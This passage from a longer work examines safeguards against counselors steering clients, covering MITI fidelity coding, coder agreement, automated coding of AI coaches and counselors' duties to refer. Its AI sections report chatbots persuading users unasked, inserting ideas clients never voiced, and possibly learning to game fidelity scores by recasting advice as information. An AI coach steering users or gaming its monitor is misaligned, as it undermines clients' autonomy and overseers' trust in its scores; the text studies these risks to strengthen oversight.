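The original exchange falls below the fair level for complex reflections, while the rewritten one reaches the good level on both measures that have thresholds. Eight volleys are too few for global ratings. If a coder gave the full 20 minutes a 4 for Cultivating Change Talk, a 4 for Softening Sustain Talk, a 3 for Partnership and a 4 for Empathy, the Technical score would be 4 and the Relational score 3.5.

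The rewritten version is kinder and gives the man an easy way to refuse. But the counselor recommends the same thing in both versions, and he may be more likely to do it when she doesn't insult him. In the third volley she also tells him he is starting to wonder whether the beers are worth it, which he never said. She may have understood him well or given him the idea, but she gets credit for a Complex Reflection either way.

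### Who chose the goal?

The Technical score rewards a kind of steering through selective attention, done openly and on purpose. The manual's examples of top-level work on change talk include one in which "the clinician shapes the client's language in favor of change" over a series of exchanges. A counselor who asked the man with equal interest what he would lose by drinking less would get a low rating for Softening Sustain Talk.

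Moyers and colleagues write that the MITI is of little value when a counselor is in equipoise, meaning she doesn't want to influence the client toward any particular goal. They also advise against using it when the goal is to make a decision, because coders would have to listen for statements about deciding instead of statements favoring one side.

The counselor whose follow-up questions nudged her client toward leaving his father's building firm would do well on both technical ratings if her coder's form listed "leave the firm" as the goal. The same recording would get low ratings on both if the form listed "stay at the firm." The coder could not tell from the form who had chosen the goal.

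The Partnership rating partly reflects how goals are set. A counselor who prescribes them should score 1, and one who genuinely negotiates them may score 5. But the client and counselor may have settled the goal months before the 20 minutes that the coder hears. A high MITI score is therefore good evidence of how a counselor influences her client, but not of whether the client chose the goal.

A defender of motivational interviewing could answer that a man who walks into an alcohol clinic has usually chosen the goal himself, and that dwelling on the pleasures of drinking doesn't help him. That is reasonable for clients who come on their own, but less convincing for people on probation or a man whose wife made the appointment.

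Coders could adapt the MITI to test for a slant by scoring one recording twice, with opposite change goals. A counselor who favors neither goal should get similar technical ratings both times. But a client who talks mostly about one option will draw more responses about it, even from a neutral counselor. Coders would therefore have to compare how the counselor responded to each kind of statement, allowing for how often the client made it.

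The MITI would still miss some small forms of steering. It has no code for vague praise or for "Okay, all right. Good," which resembles the murmurs in the hm-hm experiments. It also leaves out client change talk, as CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* explains, so the scores can't show whether the counselor's influence worked. Longer coding systems do measure change talk.

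### Agreement between coders

A score is useful only if another coder would give roughly the same one. Researchers usually measure this agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), on which 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, 0.75 or more is excellent, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, and anything below 0.40 is poor.

At a Stockholm coding laboratory that used an earlier version of the MITI, coders agreed most on the behaviors that matter least for steering. Beckman, Lindqvist and colleagues (2022), in *Correspondence between practitioners' self-assessment and independent motivational interviewing treatment integrity ratings*, report intraclass correlations (ICCs) of 0.97 for closed questions, 0.98 for open questions and 0.82 for simple reflections. The ICC was 0.58 for MI non-adherent behavior and 0.44 for the ratings of Evocation and Direction, which covered how counselors drew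 out clients' reasons for change and kept sessions focused on change.

The ICC for non-adherent behavior may be low partly because the behavior is rare. If most recordings contain one confrontation or none, a single disagreement will lower the ICC considerably. But a reviewer looking for pressure on clients would want coders to agree about these rare events.

Coders can agree less outside specialist laboratories. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* describes a trial whose researchers dropped all the global ratings from their analysis because coders agreed too little on them, and kept only the behavior counts.

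*The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Code (MITI 4)* (Moyers, Rowell and colleagues, 2016) describes a revision that added ratings of how counselors attend to clients' language and assessed autonomy more rigorously. The figures from Stockholm don't show how well coders agree on the newer ratings.

### Counselors' ratings of themselves

Coding is needed because counselors' assessments of their own sessions can be inaccurate. *A small study of training in motivational interviewing* (Miller and Mount, 2001) followed 22 counselors who took a single MI workshop, 15 of whom completed the study. On questionnaires they reported large gains in skill, but their recordings showed more modest gains, and their clients didn't respond any differently.

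*A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, Yahne and colleagues, 2004) includes a later account of the study. After training, the probation counselors' responses consistent with motivational interviewing (MI), such as reflection, rose by 47 percent, but responses that conflict with MI, such as confrontation, did not significantly decrease. The trainers also offered up to six free follow-up consultations, but the median number that counselors attended was zero.

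*Correspondence of Motivational Enhancement Treatment Integrity Ratings among Therapists, Supervisors, and Observers* (Martino, Ball and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings by therapists, supervisors and independent observers in community drug treatment programs. The three groups agreed reasonably well about whether therapists had used several basic techniques, but both therapists and supervisors judged the work more favorably than the observers did.

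Beckman and colleagues tested whether regular feedback would make self-ratings more accurate. They studied 134 employees of a Swedish agency that runs institutions for troubled young people and adults with substance use disorders. Some had six monthly telephone feedback sessions based on MITI scores of their recordings, and others had the agency's usual group supervision. Self-ratings were weakly related to coders' scores in both groups. Over the year, self-ratings moved somewhat closer to coders' scores on four measures, but no more with MITI feedback than without it.

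The result for autonomy is the most relevant to steering. The correlation between staff's and coders' ratings of how well staff had supported clients' autonomy ranged from −0.13 to 0.28 across both groups and all three assessments, so a helper's belief that she leaves decisions to her clients is poor evidence that she does.

This was a limited test of feedback, because staff never saw their own ratings beside the coders' scores and about 40 percent of participants dropped out. Self-assessment may also be easier in some therapies. *Assessing fidelity to family-based treatment* describes research by Hogue and colleagues in which therapists' ratings of their family therapy matched observers' ratings, but their ratings of motivational interviewing combined with cognitive behavior therapy did not.

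### Keeping the skill after a workshop

Miller and his colleagues ran a larger trial to find out what makes MI training last. They randomly assigned 140 licensed professionals who treated substance use disorders to five groups. Four groups attended a two-day workshop. Of these, one got nothing more at first, one received coders' feedback on its recordings, one had up to six half-hour coaching calls, and one had both feedback and calls. The fifth group studied a book and videotapes while waiting for the workshop.

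The table shows average ratings of "MI spirit," an overall judgment on a seven-point scale from an older coding system. Another clinical trial had set a rating of 5 as its proficiency standard.

| Group | Before training | Just after the workshop | Four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book and videotapes only | 3.65 | – | 4.13 |
| Workshop only | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
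| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 |

Counselors who had only the workshop lost part of their gain in skill within four months, while those who also had feedback or coaching kept theirs. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because a combined test of six skill measures found no significant difference among the four workshop groups, and only 14 of the 24 workshop-only counselors sent in a recording at four months. Participants also chose which sessions to submit, so the recordings show what they could do when they knew someone would be listening.

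The comparison with the waiting group is stronger and directly relevant to pressure. At four months, trained counselors gave far fewer responses that conflict with MI, such as confrontation, but not significantly more of the responses that MI recommends. This was the opposite of what had happened with the probation counselors. These participants had volunteered and were already fairly skilled, so the same training may not work for counselors whose employers require it.

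Only the group with both feedback and coaching showed a significant improvement with real clients, who produced more change talk and less resistance than clients had before the training. Miller and colleagues reasonably treat this as a success, since change talk tends to predict better results. But the result also raises a concern about steering, because these counselors put less open pressure on clients, and their clients argued more strongly for the goal the counselors were working toward.

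Feedback was also slow, and counselors usually waited four to six weeks for a report on a recording. That may be soon enough to help a client who is still in treatment, but too late to change the next session.

Supervisors can score recordings themselves, which should be faster. Two U.S. federal agencies helped produce a toolkit for this, MIA-STEP ("Motivational Interviewing Assessment: Supervisory Tools for Enhancing Proficiency"). It gives supervisors in community programs a set of items for rating their therapists' use of motivational interviewing. Supervisors tend to rate more generously than outsiders, which is a reason to have someone else check a sample of their scores.

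Supervision based on coding doesn't guarantee better results than ordinary supervision. In the Swedish trial, participants' motivational interviewing skills improved over time, but neither kind of supervision proved more effective. The coders also supervised the staff and knew which group each participant belonged to.

### Fidelity and clients' results

In a 2010 meta-analysis, Webb and colleagues found that the average correlation between how closely counselors followed a treatment manual and how well their clients did was close to zero.

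Fidelity may still matter despite that result. Therapists in trials have usually had the same training and monitoring, so they may differ too little in adherence for its effect to be visible. Clients also influence how closely therapists follow the manual. If a counselor follows it closely when a client is doing badly and less closely when the client is doing well, high adherence will be associated with poor results even if it helps. Manuals may also include many steps that make no difference.

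Some studies of MI have linked fidelity to client outcomes. Martino, Ball and Nich reported that fidelity ratings were related to changes in clients' motivation during sessions and to the share of urine tests that were drug-free. DeVargas (2018), in *Motivational Interviewing and the Family Check-Up*, used the MITI to score feedback sessions with 134 young adults. Closer adherence was associated with more change talk, and several measures of adherence predicted decreases in risky behavior. But only four therapists conducted the sessions, so the results may partly reflect other differences between them.

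A weak link between fidelity scores and client outcomes would be a serious problem if sessions were coded to improve clients' health, but it matters less if they are coded to guard against steering. A rule against unasked persuasion could be worth enforcing even if it didn't help clients recover faster, just as patients are entitled to refuse treatment whether or not refusing is good for them.

### The cost of coding

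Fidelity coding is mostly a research and training tool. Beckman and colleagues observe that evaluations of practitioners' competence rely heavily on self-report. *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment* explains that self-reports are appealing because they are quick, cheap, and easy to fit into electronic records.

Coders need a lot of training. Those at the Stockholm laboratory complete 120 hours of it, code recordings together every week, and twice a year all score the same 12 recordings to check their agreement. Even researchers with funding for this work code only a sample. *A qualitative interview study of patient experiences of receiving motivational enhancement therapy* draws on a Swedish treatment trial in which staff recorded every session for which the patient consented, and outside experts scored 10 percent of the recordings.

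A counselor in ordinary practice who holds 20 sessions a week for 50 weeks has 1,000 sessions a year. At the same rate, coding 20 minutes from a tenth of them would take at least 33 hours of listening, plus time for scoring, double-checking and feedback. Shorter samples could reduce this. Caperton and colleagues found that coding about nine minutes, or a third of an MI session, gave results close to those for the whole session.

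A clinic could code four randomly chosen segments per counselor each year with less than an hour and a half of listening, so lack of time is a poor reason to code none. Random selection would matter more than the number of segments, because a counselor who picks her own recordings can leave out the sessions in which she argued. From four segments, coders might well detect a habit of confronting clients, but they would be unlikely to detect that she encourages clients to leave their marriages, since perhaps only one segment would concern a marriage. To find that kind of slant, they would need many sessions about the same decision, which could take years to collect for a human counselor.

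## Automated fidelity coding and its use on AI coaches

Fidelity coding is the easiest of the six safeguards to apply to AI coaches, because their sessions are already text. If software does the coding, the company can score every conversation instead of a small sample.

Coding from a transcript also misses less when the client types to an AI coach, because the transcript contains everything the client saw. A transcript of a spoken session omits the counselor's tone of voice.

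### From transcript to scores

*Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) describes AutoMISC, a University of Toronto program that uses a language model to code MI sessions. It follows the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, which is older and more detailed than the MITI. The program has 19 codes for the counselor and 17 for the client, so it can also measure change talk.

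The program first uses a language model to split each speaker's turn into utterances. It needs the model because an utterance is a complete thought, which can take up two sentences or half of one. For example, a counselor expresses two thoughts in one sentence by telling a client, "You badly want to quit, but you doubt that you can."

The model then classifies each utterance, first into a broad group and then into a specific code within it. It receives the three preceding turns, since the client may have given permission for advice a turn or two earlier. The program had trouble detecting subtle forms of permission, so Ali added an instruction to reason step by step about whether the client had given it.

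The program then adds up the codes to calculate summary scores, including the percentage of counselor responses that are consistent with MI, the ratio of reflections to questions, and the percentage of client utterances that are change talk.

Finally, people have to check a sample of the automated codes. Four students coded ten conversations between smokers and a chatbot, totaling 821 utterances, and experienced motivational interviewing clinicians helped them settle disagreements. The automated coding program, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, matched the students' agreed codes 70 percent of the time.

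The macro F1 score was weaker, at about 0.42 out of 1. An F1 score combines the share of a code's real examples that the program finds with the share of the program's labels for that code that are right. The macro score averages this across all codes, so a code that appears twice counts as much as one that appears two hundred times. The low average suggests that the program handles common codes well and many rare ones badly. Ali refined the instructions and chose the best settings using these same utterances, so the program may do worse on new conversations.

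The program did much better when it only had to choose the broad group, with a macro F1 of 0.80 for counselor speech. One of those groups combines unsolicited advice, warnings, orders and confrontation. A reviewer worried about pressure on clients could use that group without relying on the finer distinctions.

The OpenAI models took about two seconds per utterance, or under three minutes for an average conversation. Two smaller models ran on a laptop, which would let a clinic keep its transcripts private, but they matched the human codes only 56 and 57 percent of the time.

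Software can also check a reply before the client sees it. In MIBot, the chatbot that talked to the smokers, a second model checks each draft for harmful content, such as encouragement to smoke, and MIBot writes a new draft if any is found. It never needed more than four attempts to produce an acceptable reply. The check doesn't cover pressure on the client, but a developer could add one for unasked advice.

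### Two measures of agreement

Simple percentages can make a program look better than it is at finding rare behavior. Suppose a human coder and a program search the same 200 utterances for confrontation.

| | Program: confrontation | Program: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: confrontation | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human: something else | 1 | 194 | 195 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

The program's codes match the human codes on 195 of the 200 utterances, or 97.5 percent, but the program found only one of the five confrontations. Most of the matches were on utterances that were clearly not confrontational.

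Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each used the labels as often as they actually did:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is (5/200 × 2/200) + (195/200 × 198/200), or 0.9655. Kappa is therefore (0.975 − 0.9655) / (1 − 0.9655), or about 0.28. By a common convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement and one above 0.60 is substantial.

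In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two human coders on 72 messages. Trained facilitators wrote the messages to a chatbot playing a teenager, during two practice sessions for a Colombian school program on alcohol and drugs. One coder marked a single message as confrontation. GPT-4.1 marked none, so it agreed with that coder on 98.6 percent of messages, but the kappa was exactly 0.

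The other human coder didn't mark that message either, so the kappa between the two human coders was also 0. The message may have been a borderline case. With only one possible example, the study can't show whether the program would recognize a confrontation.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can mislead in a different way. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than disagreement between coders. Suppose one coder counts 0, 1, 0 and 1 attempts to persuade in four sessions, and another counts 1, 0, 0 and 1. The ICC is 0. If they add a fifth session, in which a very pushy counselor gets counts of 20 and 19, the ICC for all five rises above 0.99, even though the coders agree no better about the first four.

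### Persuasion and confrontation

The highest reported agreement on confrontation comes from *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026). An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist coded 100 transcripts with the MITI, and their ICC was 0.99 for Confront and 0.74 for Persuade. But the transcripts included 15 in which a model played an impatient, directive counselor, and most of the confrontations were presumably in those. The 0.99 is therefore mainly evidence that two people can recognize blatant confrontation.

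Human coders agreed less on codes that separate advice from facts and shared decisions from imposed ones. The ICC was 0.55 for Giving Information and 0.42 for Seeking Collaboration. It is hard to test a program on distinctions that people can't make consistently.

The coding scheme that Cardozo and colleagues used has no code for persuasion. Their program did well on messages with fairly obvious wording, with kappas of 0.91 for giving information and 0.66 to 0.77 for affirmations and open questions. It found no complex reflections, while the human coders found three and four. This could be a serious gap for anyone checking whether a coach steers clients, because a complex reflection can suggest an idea to the client.

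They also gave the program a 21-item checklist for each session, which includes whether the student or the facilitator came up with the goals and strategies. Nothing in the MITI comes as close to measuring who chose the goal. Across all the items, the program's kappa was 0.67 with one human coder and 0.26 with the other, while the kappa between the two coders was 0.53. In the second session the program ticked 20 of the 21 items, compared with 16 and 17 for the coders, so it may tick too many.

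Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues (2026), in *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment*, tested a platform that both conducts and scores sessions. They used 133 MI sessions and 103 cognitive behavior therapy sessions, with scripted profiles of novice and expert therapists. In the MI sessions, the expert profiles averaged 4.38 and the novice profiles 1.13. The platform's scores agreed closely with practicing therapists' consensus ratings, with ICCs of 0.926 for MI and 0.900 for cognitive behavior therapy. It also identified low-quality sessions in an outside set of MI transcripts with 91.7 percent accuracy.

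These results suggest that the platform can identify bad therapy. They are weaker evidence that it can tell a good session from one that is slightly too pushy, because the novice and expert profiles were so far apart. If the therapists' sample included both profiles, the high ICCs may partly reflect the gap between them, much as the pushy fifth session raised the ICC in the example.

### MITI scores of AI counselors

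Language models can score very well on the MITI. Jha and colleagues gave ten models detailed instructions on MI and had them write replies for 96 handcrafted transcripts. All ten showed fair to good competence on the global ratings, and their median count of persuasion and confrontation was zero. The researchers then tested the best three on 34 recorded sessions between patients with substance use problems and an addiction psychiatrist at an Indian hospital.

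| | Psychiatrist | Three AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts, and the psychiatrist ranked first on 7. Jha and colleagues caution that these rankings may be an artifact of the scoring. A therapist's "yeah" may be the most natural and helpful reply, but it receives no code, while a complex reflection raises the score.

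The psychiatrist had as much time as she wanted to write the handcrafted transcripts, and in them she used more affirmations, invitations to collaborate and statements of autonomy than any model did. Most of the models used these sparingly. The psychiatrist was also one of the two coders. The coders weren't told who had written each transcript, but she might have recognized her own lines.

A Chinese study found more open pressure. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, trained three fairly small models on 2,000 MI-style conversations. In 30 conversations, researchers then played clients who wanted to lose weight, sleep better or use their phones less. Two human coders scored these conversations and 30 real MI sessions, which the researchers had translated from English. The table gives averages per conversation.

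| | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM-4 | Llama 3 | Human counselors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 18.3 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Persuade | 3.83 | 2.30 | 3.40 | 1.57 |
| Persuade with Permission | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Confront | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| MI-adherent share | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The models persuaded more than the human counselors did, even though the models' conversations had about a third as many exchanges. Their replies were about twice as long, but the models still persuaded roughly two to four times as often per word. About a third of the human counselors' persuasion came with permission, compared with 8 percent or less of the models'.

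The last row of the table obscures this difference because it gives MI-adherent remarks, such as affirmations, as a share of all adherent and non-adherent remarks. A model can therefore offset unsolicited advice in this score by praising the client. Shares recalculated from the average counts are 0.65, 0.74 and 0.60 for the models and 0.76 for the humans. The mismatch with the table isn't necessarily an error, since an average of ratios need not equal a ratio of averages, but the recalculated shares make the models look less like human counselors.

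Hu and colleagues describe persuasion as infrequent in both groups and conclude that the models are good at avoiding it. Their counts support the claim that the models avoid confrontation, but not that they avoid persuasion. The comparison is rough because the two groups discussed different topics and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Still, an AI coach can evidently be polite and pushy at once, and a combined score for "non-adherent" behavior would make this easy to miss.

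MIBot had the opposite problem, because almost every conversation passed. Ali ran the coding program on 199 conversations with paid volunteers who smoked, and it rated 99 percent of the chatbot's responses as consistent with MI. In a public collection of human counseling sessions, the figure was 88 percent for those experts had judged high-quality and 44 percent for the rest. A week after the conversations, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. But the study had no comparison group, and the researchers had mostly selected people with low confidence, some of whom would probably have become more confident anyway.

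The share of MI-consistent responses was unrelated to how much a smoker's confidence changed. Nearly every conversation had the same score, so this result is unsurprising and doesn't show that fidelity is irrelevant. But a reviewer couldn't have used the score to choose which conversations to read.

### Fixed client replies

In the Indian comparison, the model wrote one new reply at each turn of every transcript. It received the real conversation so far, including the psychiatrist's replies but not its own earlier ones. The client's next line was always the one he had originally said to the psychiatrist.

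In one session, a man described how his father used to drink heavily in the morning. The psychiatrist asked, "No dilution?" and the man answered, "No, nothing." In Gemini's version, a reflection about the line the father had crossed replaces the psychiatrist's question, so the man's answer no longer fits what comes before it.

A little later, the man said that he was more into sports and hadn't smoked or drunk until he graduated. The psychiatrist said, "Okay." Gemini told him that he had made "a very conscious choice" to go in a different direction from his father, which he hadn't said. In a live conversation, he might have corrected the model, or accepted the idea and begun to describe himself that way, but here his next line was already fixed.

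Fixed replies make the comparison fairer in one respect, because every model faces the same client. But the method can't measure steering, which depends on what the client says and does next. A model's mistakes also can't build up, because each reply follows a human therapist's work. Grow Therapy's clinicians found that the coach tended to side with clients more and more over a long conversation, which would hardly show up in such a test.

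Scores from live conversations have been lower. Jha and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and averaged 2.5 on the Technical score and 2.7 on the Relational score, both below the MITI's fair level. They suggest that GPT-4o's simpler instructions may explain the difference. The live format could be another reason.

### One model judging another

In the MIBot conversations, GPT-4.1 coded replies written by GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company. Models with similar training may miss the same errors. For example, if one model tends to present a client's vague remark as a decision to change, a related model may code this as good listening.

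Human checks are the obvious remedy, but Ali used them on ten conversations, which is too few for rare codes. Those conversations contained 580 counselor utterances, so if one in a hundred were unsolicited persuasion, the sample would include about six examples. To find fifty, people would have to code around 5,000 utterances.

The Indian study included directive transcripts on which its human coders could disagree. With less work, an auditor could mix similar transcripts into a coach's ordinary conversations and count how many the program detects. These transcripts should include mild pressure as well as open bullying.

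With enough examples, an auditor could also correct the program's totals. The estimated true rate of persuasion is

(flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the program catches 60 percent of persuasive utterances, wrongly flags 2 percent of the others and flags 5 percent of all utterances, the true rate is about (5 − 2) / (60 − 2), or 5.2 percent. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, so an update to either the coach or the coding program would require a new human-coded sample.

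Auditors could use a model from another company as a second coder. Ali compared the accuracy of models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google, but did not check whether OpenAI's models scored other OpenAI models more leniently. In the Indian and Chinese studies, people coded the AI counselors' sessions, which avoids this problem but gives up most of the savings from automated coding.

### Training toward the score

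Ali proposes improving coaches by using fidelity codes as reward signals, so that training makes high-scoring replies more likely. But a coach could learn to score well while still pressuring the client just as much. For example, a coach trained to avoid the MITI's Persuade code could keep giving the same advice but phrase it as general information.

Revising a model's instructions can also fit it to the measure used to score it, though more mildly than reward training does. Jha and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to make the models adhere more closely to motivational interviewing (MI), then scored the models on MI adherence. The final instructions list more change talk and less sustain talk among the signs of success. They also require the model to be "selective in summarising, to highlight change talk," which would tend to raise the Technical score.

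Novices who received feedback from the Kamaleddin platform scored better on most criteria in later sessions. They could have become more skilled, but if the same program gives both the feedback and the later scores, the improvement may partly reflect learning to do what the program scores highly. Only independent coders could determine how much of the improvement is real.

MIBot's results hint that building a chatbot around a fidelity measure can make it seem less empathic to users. The first version used a single set of instructions to write each reply. In the second, one model chose a technique from a list based on the MITI, and another wrote a reply using it. The ratio of reflections to questions rose from 0.9 to 1.7, closer to what the manual recommends, but smokers' average rating of the chatbot's empathy fell from 42 to 36 out of 50. The researchers did not randomly assign people to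 the two versions, so other differences may have contributed.

The best protection is probably a test that the developer hasn't seen. Auditors could keep their planted transcripts secret and replace them regularly, or measure something the coach wasn't trained on, such as whether clients feel free to disagree. None of these studies tried either approach.

### Influence over many conversations

A coach can score well in every conversation and still change a client's views a great deal over six months. Each reflection may add only a little to what the client said, and she may come to treat the additions as her own views. The studies here scored conversations one at a time, so they could not detect this.

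Ali developed an adaptable measure that gives each client utterance a value from −2 (a firm commitment against change) to +2 (a firm commitment to change) and fits a line through the values over the conversation. A rising line means the client talked more in favor of quitting as the conversation went on. In the first version of MIBot, smokers with steeper lines tended to gain more confidence by the following week, though the correlation was modest (0.28). In the second version, the correlation was weaker (0.20) and not statistically significant.

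The Toronto work treats a rising line as a sign of success, but it could equally be a sign of influence. It may be both when a smoker came for help with quitting. If a woman who is unsure about her marriage had a line that rose toward divorce over twenty conversations, that would be a reason to read the conversations, especially if the coach's other clients showed the same trend. People would have to check those cases, because clients also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the coach.

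### Private scores

Automated coding gives a company a detailed account of how its AI coach treats clients, but using it doesn't oblige the company to share that account. Grow Therapy, for example, hasn't published how often its coach does badly.

The Toronto researchers were more open. They released the coding program as open-source software and published the data from the first version's trial, so outsiders can recode the conversations and dispute the results. A company with paying clients could hardly publish its transcripts, but it could let an outside auditor draw a random sample, under a confidentiality agreement and with clients' consent.

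Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help. The researchers in the Chinese study wrote client profiles, held conversations with each model and had people code the results. Anyone who can open an account with an AI coach could do the same and publish separate counts for persuasion and confrontation. Such a test would miss how the coach uses months of a real client's history, which only the company can see.

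## Duties to refer

Duties to refer require a counselor, under certain conditions, to stop working with a client and help him find someone else. They address the risk that a counselor, even one with excellent fidelity scores, keeps a client who gets nothing from the sessions. An AI coach may also keep such a user.

The best-known duties to refer in the United States come from two professional codes. Counselors follow the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2014), and psychologists follow the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Standard 10.10 of the psychologists' code covers the end of therapy.

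### When a counselor has to stop

A counselor who treats anxiety may learn that her client has a severe eating disorder. If she lacks the competence to help him, the counselors' code forbids her to continue. She must know of suitable services and suggest them, and if he declines them all, she must still end the relationship. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* interprets the psychologists' standard similarly, as applying to a therapist who no longer has the competence a client needs.

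The duty to refer limits steering because a client who trusts a counselor about panic attacks may trust her just as much about food. When a client declines a referral, the code doesn't accept his wish to stay as a reason to continue. This also limits steering, because that wish may partly reflect the counselor's influence over him.

A counselor must also stop when it becomes "reasonably apparent" that the client no longer needs help, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed. *Client Termination*, guidance from the insurer The Trust, quotes almost the same wording from the psychologists' standard. Without this rule, a counselor could go on influencing a client for as long as the client kept paying. But the counselor herself usually decides whether the lack of benefit is apparent, and she has reasons not to see it.

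The provision on danger mainly protects the counselor. Under both codes, she may end the relationship if the client or someone close to the client threatens her. This also helps indirectly, to some extent, to prevent steering, since a counselor who is afraid of a client's husband may start giving whatever advice keeps him calm.

The counselors' code lets a counselor break confidentiality to protect a client from serious and foreseeable harm, but it also forbids abandoning the client. So if a client becomes suicidal, the counselor may need to bring in other people while staying involved.

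The ban on abandonment is a safeguard because a counselor who could leave whenever she liked could threaten to leave to get her way. The code therefore requires her to prepare the client for the end of counseling, recommend other providers when necessary, and communicate openly with the client and the new practitioner during a transfer.

The code also restricts how counselors profit from referrals. A counselor may not take a commission for sending a client to a colleague. If she works for a clinic, she may not refer its clients to her own private practice unless the clinic's policies expressly allow it, and then she must tell them about their other options. These rules make it less likely that she will refer a client for her own profit.

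### Referring a client over values

The counselors' code forbids referring a client "based solely on the counselor's personally held values, attitudes, beliefs, and behaviors." A counselor who disapproves of a client's goal must put her disapproval aside, and seek training if she risks imposing her values on him.

The code was less clear in 2009, when Eastern Michigan University expelled Julea Ward from its counseling program. Ward was a high school teacher who wanted to become a school counselor. She believed her Christian faith prevented her from affirming same-sex relationships, or heterosexual relationships outside marriage. Near the end of the program, she began seeing clients under supervision. Her third client's file showed that he wanted help with a same-sex relationship.

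Ward phoned her supervisor before meeting the client. She asked whether to see him and refer him only if the session required her to affirm his relationship, or whether the school should reassign him from the start. The supervisor reassigned him. The university then held a disciplinary hearing and found that Ward had broken the code's rules against imposing values and against discrimination.

Ward sued, and the trial court ruled for the university. Writing for a federal appeals court in *Julea Ward v. Roy Wilbanks, et al*, Sutton (2012) reversed that decision and held that a jury should hear the case. The code then in force let counselors refer clients whom they felt unable to help. It also let them decline to work with terminally ill clients who wanted to explore end-of-life options, which is plainly a matter of values. Sutton thought Ward had asked for the referral to avoid imposing her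 beliefs, and he noted that the client never learned of it.

The university said it barred practicum students from referring any clients, but it could not produce a written version of the rule. It had also let a grieving student decline to counsel a grieving client. At the hearing, one professor asked Ward whether she considered her "brand of Christianity" superior to that of other Christians. Sutton concluded that a jury could reasonably find that the faculty expelled her out of hostility to her religion.

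The decision did not give counselors a right to refer clients over values. Sutton accepted that a university could probably enforce a general ban on student referrals if it actually had one and applied it evenly. No jury decided what had happened at Eastern Michigan, because the university settled for $75,000, according to FIRE's *After Sixth Circuit Loss, Eastern Michigan U Settles with Expelled Counseling Student*.

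A month before the ruling, another appeals court had decided a case that resembles this one, though the student's plan was very different. Jennifer Keeton, a counseling student at Augusta State University in Georgia, told a classmate that if a client said he was gay, she would tell him his behavior was morally wrong and try to change it. If that failed, she would refer him to someone who practiced conversion therapy.

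The faculty required Keeton to complete a remediation plan before she could counsel anyone. She had to attend three workshops, read ten articles, spend more time with gay and transgender people, and write a monthly reflection on what she had learned. She alleged that officials had told her to choose between the Bible and the code of ethics, which they denied. Keeton first agreed to the plan, then refused it and sued, and the university expelled her.

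In *Keeton v. Anderson-Wiley*, Barkett (2011) upheld the trial court's refusal to block the university. She concluded from the evidence that the faculty had acted because Keeton intended to impose her views on clients, and that they would have let Keeton keep those views. Faculty members testified that students with the same beliefs had succeeded in the program.

Sutton saw little conflict between the two decisions, since Keeton wanted to change her clients while Ward only wanted to avoid affirming them. A referral can also steer a client. If Keeton failed to change a client, she planned to refer him to someone who would keep trying. A duty to refer can therefore limit steering only if the choice of the next helper serves the client's goals.

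### The 2014 code and Tennessee's law

The American Counseling Association had filed a brief supporting the university against Ward. Its chief professional officer, David Kaplan, was the university's expert witness and wrote that refusing to counsel someone about sexual orientation clearly violated the code. But Sutton pointed out that Kaplan had said elsewhere he knew many counselors who referred gay and lesbian clients who wanted to talk about their relationships. One of Ward's textbooks cited a 2003 study in which about 40 percent of counselors had referred clients because of value conflicts over sexual practices.

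The American Counseling Association added its present ban on referring clients because of the counselor's own values to its 2014 code. In Counseling Today's *A living document of ethical guidance* (2014), Kaplan described the new code as completing a shift from the counselor's needs to the client's. The ban will probably last, since a revised text of the *ACA Code of Ethics* keeps it. The revised text also directs counselors to respect "the clients' goals" and to seek supervision as well as training. NBCC's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) reported in January that the association aimed to adopt a final version in the fall.

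Tennessee took the opposite position in 2016. Under the *2016 Tennessee Code* (2016), no counselor has to serve a client "as to goals, outcomes, or behaviors" that conflict with her sincerely held principles, religious or not. She must coordinate a referral to someone who will provide the counseling, and she can't use the exemption if the client is in imminent danger of harming himself or others. A client can't sue her for refusing, and the state can't prosecute her. The section doesn't mention licensing boards, but a board would struggle to punish a counselor for declining work that no one can legally require of her.

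Tennessee Governor Bill Haslam said in the *Haslam Statement on Senate Bill 1556* that the bill's referral requirement and danger exception had answered his concern about clients going without care. He compared counselors with doctors and lawyers, who can also send clients elsewhere. The Biblical Recorder reported that the American Counseling Association condemned the law as discriminatory against gay people.

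### Should a counselor who objects stay or go?

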